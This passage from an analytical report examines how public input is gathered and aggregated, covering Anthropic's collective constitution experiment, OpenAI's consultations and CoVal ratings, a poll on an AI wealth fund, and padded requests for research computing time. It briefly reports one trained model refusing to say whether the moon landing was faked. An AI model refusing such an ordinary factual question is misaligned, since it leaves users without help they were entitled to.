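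The rules also usually recommend the same proposal, despite the debate about them. They differed in under 1% of the possible scenarios with these three values, and in about 17% when outcomes could be any number from 1 to 101. In three existing collections of moral and social judgements, the share of disagreements ranged from 0.7% to 15%.

The participants were American adults recruited online, 102 in each version of the experiment. They belonged to none of the three groups and had no stake in which proposal won. That makes them reasonable judges of fairness, but someone who stood to save $101 might judge differently.

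GPT-4 also preferred the product's choice when the rules disagreed. But when the rules agreed, it picked the recommended proposal more often than chance in only one of the four versions with the three fixed values. A proxy that agrees with people on the difficult cases can therefore fail on the easy ones, so a designer should test both.

Averaging people's weights, as the heart study did, is equivalent to using the sum. To use the product instead, the researchers would have had to keep the 26 sets of weights separate and multiply the participants' values for each policy. This would have required no more queries, but a policy that one participant considered almost worthless would score badly even if the other 25 liked it.

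## Public consultations and allocation schemes in use

AI companies have consulted the public on how their chatbots should behave, but treated the answers as advice. Managers of shared research computers ask users for information before allocating computing time, and their decisions are binding, so users can gain by misreporting.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly on a list of written principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model picks whichever of two responses better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from these picks. Anthropic's staff had compiled the principles, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write an alternative list.

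*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but its totals work out to about 38. The researchers may have divided by the number of statements, which does give 34, or the vote count may include people they later excluded.

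The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that it considered duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. A person who cast 38 votes judged at most 14% of the remaining statements and about 3% of all those submitted. At ten seconds a vote, this would have taken a little over six minutes.

Moderation also narrowed the subject. One rejected statement was that people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI. That is a view about who should receive a benefit, and the exercise covered only how a model should behave.

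The sample matched American adults on age, gender, income and region, but not on race. It also left out people who knew little about AI. Huang and colleagues assumed that this wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the project, participants had to have read about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. In pilots without the filter, people were confused and submitted statements that had nothing to do with AI.

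### From votes to principles

Polis treats the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to place everybody on a map. K-means then sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In this case it produced two groups, A and B.

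The researchers scored each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus":

*GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)*

A statement that 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with scores 0.38, while one with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42. Like the Nash product, the formula penalises an outcome that one side dislikes. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% support in each group.

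There were too few votes to support such an exact cut-off. If people spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139 votes, or about 70 from each group if the groups were the same size. With 70 votes, an estimate of 85% can easily be off by eight percentage points, and the score by about 0.1. The median statement scored 0.70, so chance probably decided whether many statements near the cut-off became rules.

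A statement could pass even if 15% of each group rejected it, and nobody recorded how strongly those people felt. The formula also eliminates the questions people disagree about most. For example, one statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither passed, so the public constitution leaves that conflict for the developer to resolve.

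The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging kept an idea from being counted more than once when several people suggested it, but it also discarded evidence of how common the idea was. Anthropic wasn't sure merging was the right choice. The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own (Anthropic, 2023).

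### Effects on the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a bias test, including age, religion and disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

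The public model's answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less similar to those of real Americans, whatever their politics. A roughly representative group of people wrote the model's rules, but a model can follow people's wishes about how it should behave without sharing their opinions. The answers were probably less similar because the group asked for impartiality, and the model declined more often to give political opinions.

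Paid raters also compared the models and found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution was 22 Elo points ahead, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while the earlier blog post reported no significant difference. The raters came from a commercial platform, so their choices don't show whether the people who had voted on the rules would have preferred the model trained on those rules. The researchers also had no way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

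The consultation gave the participants no decision right. Anthropic trained the two models for research, and the company decided which principle from this research to add to Claude's constitution. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported in the model card that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's grants

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The grants covered design and software as well as consultations, so they don't show the cost per respondent. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found public opinion changing often, even from day to day. It gives no figures and doesn't state whether the teams questioned the same people twice. The changes may therefore include inconsistent answers from people asked twice, like those in the kidney study, or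 may only reflect differences between the people asked on different days.

Recruitment also affected the answers. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behaved. One team, which included the Taiwanese consultation project vTaiwan, reached over 1,000 people without a recruitment budget by having participants bring in others. Of its 389 statements, 307 reached a consensus of at least 70%. But people tend to invite others like themselves, so these figures don't measure how many people in any country would agree.

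Open invitations are also easier to exploit. Suppose a statement in Anthropic's exercise had 85% support in both groups, with 70 votes from each. If ten friends had joined group A and voted against it, support in that group would have fallen to 74% and the statement's score would have dropped from 0.72 to 0.63, well below the cut-off. Such a campaign is harder to organise when a survey company picks the participants.

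The Collective Dialogues team found that in every session a few people felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions, and a majority vote overruled them each time. If they cared much more than everyone else, overruling them caused the kind of loss that distortion measures. The Inclusive.AI team let people spread voting tokens over several statements to show how much each one mattered to them. It found that people considered methods fairer and more democratic if the methods both recorded strength of feeling and gave everybody an equal say.

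### Public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI then ran a larger survey about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. For every prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. In a Meta forum in October 2024, about 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how AI agents should treat their users, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

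OpenAI had one of its reasoning models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to judge without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model might have matched people's choices fairly well without the Model Spec. A second ranking without the document would have tested this.

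Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. One of their concerns was that permissive rules could allow mass manipulation. A participant judging a single political message has no reason to consider what would happen if somebody ordered a million of them, so the reviewers had relevant information that the participants lacked. But OpenAI was less likely to accept changes to the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

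### Ratings from −10 to 10

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports cardinal information from the same study. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (the model should definitely avoid this) to 10 (the model should definitely do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

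Ranking four responses provides at most 4.6 bits of information, while rating six criteria on this scale can provide 26. The extra detail makes some disagreements easier to understand. For example, one prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. One positively rated criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

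To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest possible total. Each criterion has a weight of

*average rating × (number of people who rated it)<sup>1/4</sup>*

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. When a participant wrote a criterion, only she rated it, so one person could give her own idea the same weight by rating it 10. This does little harm in a research dataset, but it would reward exaggeration if a company used the scores to train its models. A shorter version of the data avoids the problem by keeping at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, though it mostly reflects the dominant views.

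Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores by asking 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the order of about 75% of pairs when everyone's rankings for each prompt were combined. As with the digital twins of Brazilian voters, the data were more useful for predicting a group's choices than one person's. They could help a company choose a default setting, but it would still need to ask individual users what they wanted. The researchers offer the scores as a way to diagnose model behavior, and OpenAI has no obligation to act on them.

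### A poll on sharing AI wealth

These consultations concerned how AI systems should behave. Most public input on how to divide AI's benefits has come from opinion polls. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about Sanders's proposal to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. Half of the respondents read that Sanders had proposed this, and the other half read that "a Senator" had.

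| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | Sanders named (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

The headline figure of 69% support therefore comes from half of the sample. Support was five points lower when the question named Sanders, but this could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is five to six points. The difference was larger among Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026).

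Verasight's question about the stock transfer had no "don't know" option. When other questions in the same survey offered such an option, between 33% and 56% of people chose it. Many of the people who "somewhat" supported the transfer may therefore have had no settled opinion.

The question also compared the proposal only with doing nothing. Fortune (2026) describes a rival plan in which companies would donate perhaps 1% to 5% of their stock to a public fund. Suppose that, out of 100 people, all 31 opponents of the 50% transfer and 25 of its 69 supporters preferred a donated 5% stake. The smaller stake would then win by 56 to 44, although 69% support the larger one. The poll's results are consistent with either stake winning.

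Creating such a fund would "require many hard choices" (Schena, 2026), and the question left most of them out. It didn't mention who would cast the fund's votes or whether the money would go into cash payments or public services. People therefore gave one answer about both a benefit and a decision right, without learning that the proposal included a decision right.

Verasight could have learned more without asking anyone an extra question. It already showed different people different versions, so it could also have varied the size of the stake or the use of the money. With four versions, each would have gone to about 420 people, with a margin of error between five and six points.

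The format of a question matters too. Earlier that month, Verasight had people tick every AI policy they would ask politicians to adopt. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that the most popular was a tax that would pay a dividend, at 39.9%. The proposal and sample were different, so this doesn't contradict the 69%. But approving of a policy someone suggests is easier than picking it from a list as something to demand.

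Verasight weighted its June survey to match the population on characteristics such as age, race, income and past vote. It also verified phone numbers and removed people who failed attention checks. These measures catch fake and careless respondents, but they would not catch someone who wants a 10% stake and says they support 50% to push politicians in that direction.

### Padded requests for computing time

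Officials already divide one benefit, computing time on Britain's research computers. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven organisations that run, fund or oversee these computers. They also surveyed ten people, mostly system administrators and research software engineers, about how users behave.

On many of these computers, a research project first applies for a share of computing time. Its members then submit jobs, stating how many processors each job needs and for how long. The scheduler, the software that decides which job runs next, may end a job that exceeds its stated time. Researchers often don't know how long a job will take, so they ask for more time than they expect to need. Operators and survey respondents both described this padding as persistent.

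Nobody measured how large it is. Zachariadis and colleagues requested job records from British facilities, but none could release them on workable terms before the project ended. The researchers also raised job-splitting in the interviews, where a user divides a large job into small ones that fit into gaps in the schedule, but they don't report how often this happens.

Padding isn't always dishonest. In one version of Zachariadis and colleagues' model, a job that finishes in time is worth

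*V − κW − α(r − t)*

to the user, and a job that the scheduler cuts off is worth nothing. *V* is the value of the result, *W* the hours spent waiting, *κ* the cost of each of those hours, *r* the hours requested, *t* the hours used and *α* a charge for each unused hour.

Suppose *V* is 100 and *κ* is 2, and a job takes 8 hours with a probability of 80% and 12 hours otherwise. If the user requests 8 hours and waits 3, her expected payoff is 0.8 × (100 − 6) = 75.2. If she requests 12 hours and waits 6, the job is sure to finish, and her expected payoff is 88 − 3.2*α*. She therefore requests 12 hours when there is no charge, but if the charge *α* is above 4, she does better by requesting 8, even though she then loses her work 20% of the time. The charge shortens her request, but it penalizes uncertainty about the job's length rather than lying.

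Zachariadis and colleagues suggest gentler remedies. A scheduler could pause a job that runs over and put it back in the queue, so that a user who gave a low estimate would get the result late rather than lose it. Facilities could also compare requests with actual use and reduce the priority of users who keep asking for too much. The researchers want these penalties to rise gradually and be open to appeal, with a grace period for newcomers. They estimate that the checks would cost £90,000, plus £140,000 for the shared data standard they would need.

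Some facilities already do something similar. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, cancels unused credits every quarter. It also reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. A project close to its threshold could run jobs of little value to avoid a review, so high usage alone wouldn't prove that the rule works.

Operators reported that a review of applications takes 60 to 100 person-hours, not including the time applicants spend writing. DiRAC assesses about 67 applications per round, but the researchers don't connect the two figures, so the reviewing time per application is unclear. A quick route for small requests would cost about £30,000 a year and could help early-career researchers, who often lack the support to write a full application.

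Officials could go further and ask how urgent each job is. In a simulation with 500 jobs, a scheduler with full information finished all of them on time and preserved all 2,388 units of scientific value, while three practical rules preserved only 1,552 to 1,612 units. Zachariadis and colleagues take this as a reason to test a scheduler that considers a job's value, though they warn that users would exaggerate. But one of the three rules already gave priority by value, and it finished 339 jobs on time, compared with 341 for first come, first served. The scheduler with full information also knew which jobs would arrive later, so much of its advantage may come from knowledge that officials could not get by asking about urgency.

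### Results without a comparison group

| Case | Authority of the answers | Published cost | People missing or hard to reach | Checks on false or careless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution | Advice | None | People unfamiliar with generative AI | Moderation and removal of invalid participants |
| OpenAI's grants | Advice | $100,000 per team | People without good internet access | None in OpenAI's summary |
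| Model Spec survey and CoVal | Advice | None | People who don't read English | Removal of unusable criteria |
| Wealth fund poll | None | None | Weighted to match American adults | Phone verification and attention checks |
| UK research computers | Binding decisions by committees and schedulers | 60 to 100 person-hours per review | Newcomers and early-career researchers | Reviews of usage at some facilities |

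Records like these can show that a method is workable and that problems such as padding exist, but not that asking people led to a better decision, because nobody knows what the organisation would have decided without asking.

The comparison in Anthropic's exercise tested the constitution, not the consultation that produced it. A few employees told to emphasise objectivity and accessibility might have written rules with the same effect. Anthropic could have asked them to write such rules, then had the original participants choose between models trained on the two sets of rules without knowing which was which. OpenAI could have had its staff predict the survey's results beforehand. The survey would have been most useful where those predictions were wrong.

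A computing facility could test a penalty for padding requests on a random half of its projects. But both halves would share a queue, which would make their waiting times hard to compare. When Zachariadis and colleagues shortened a fifth of the jobs in a simulation, the average wait fell from 222 minutes to 195, and the waiting times of many unchanged jobs shifted as well. If the penalty shortened one half's requests, the other half might also wait less, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Applying the penalty in alternate months would reduce this problem.
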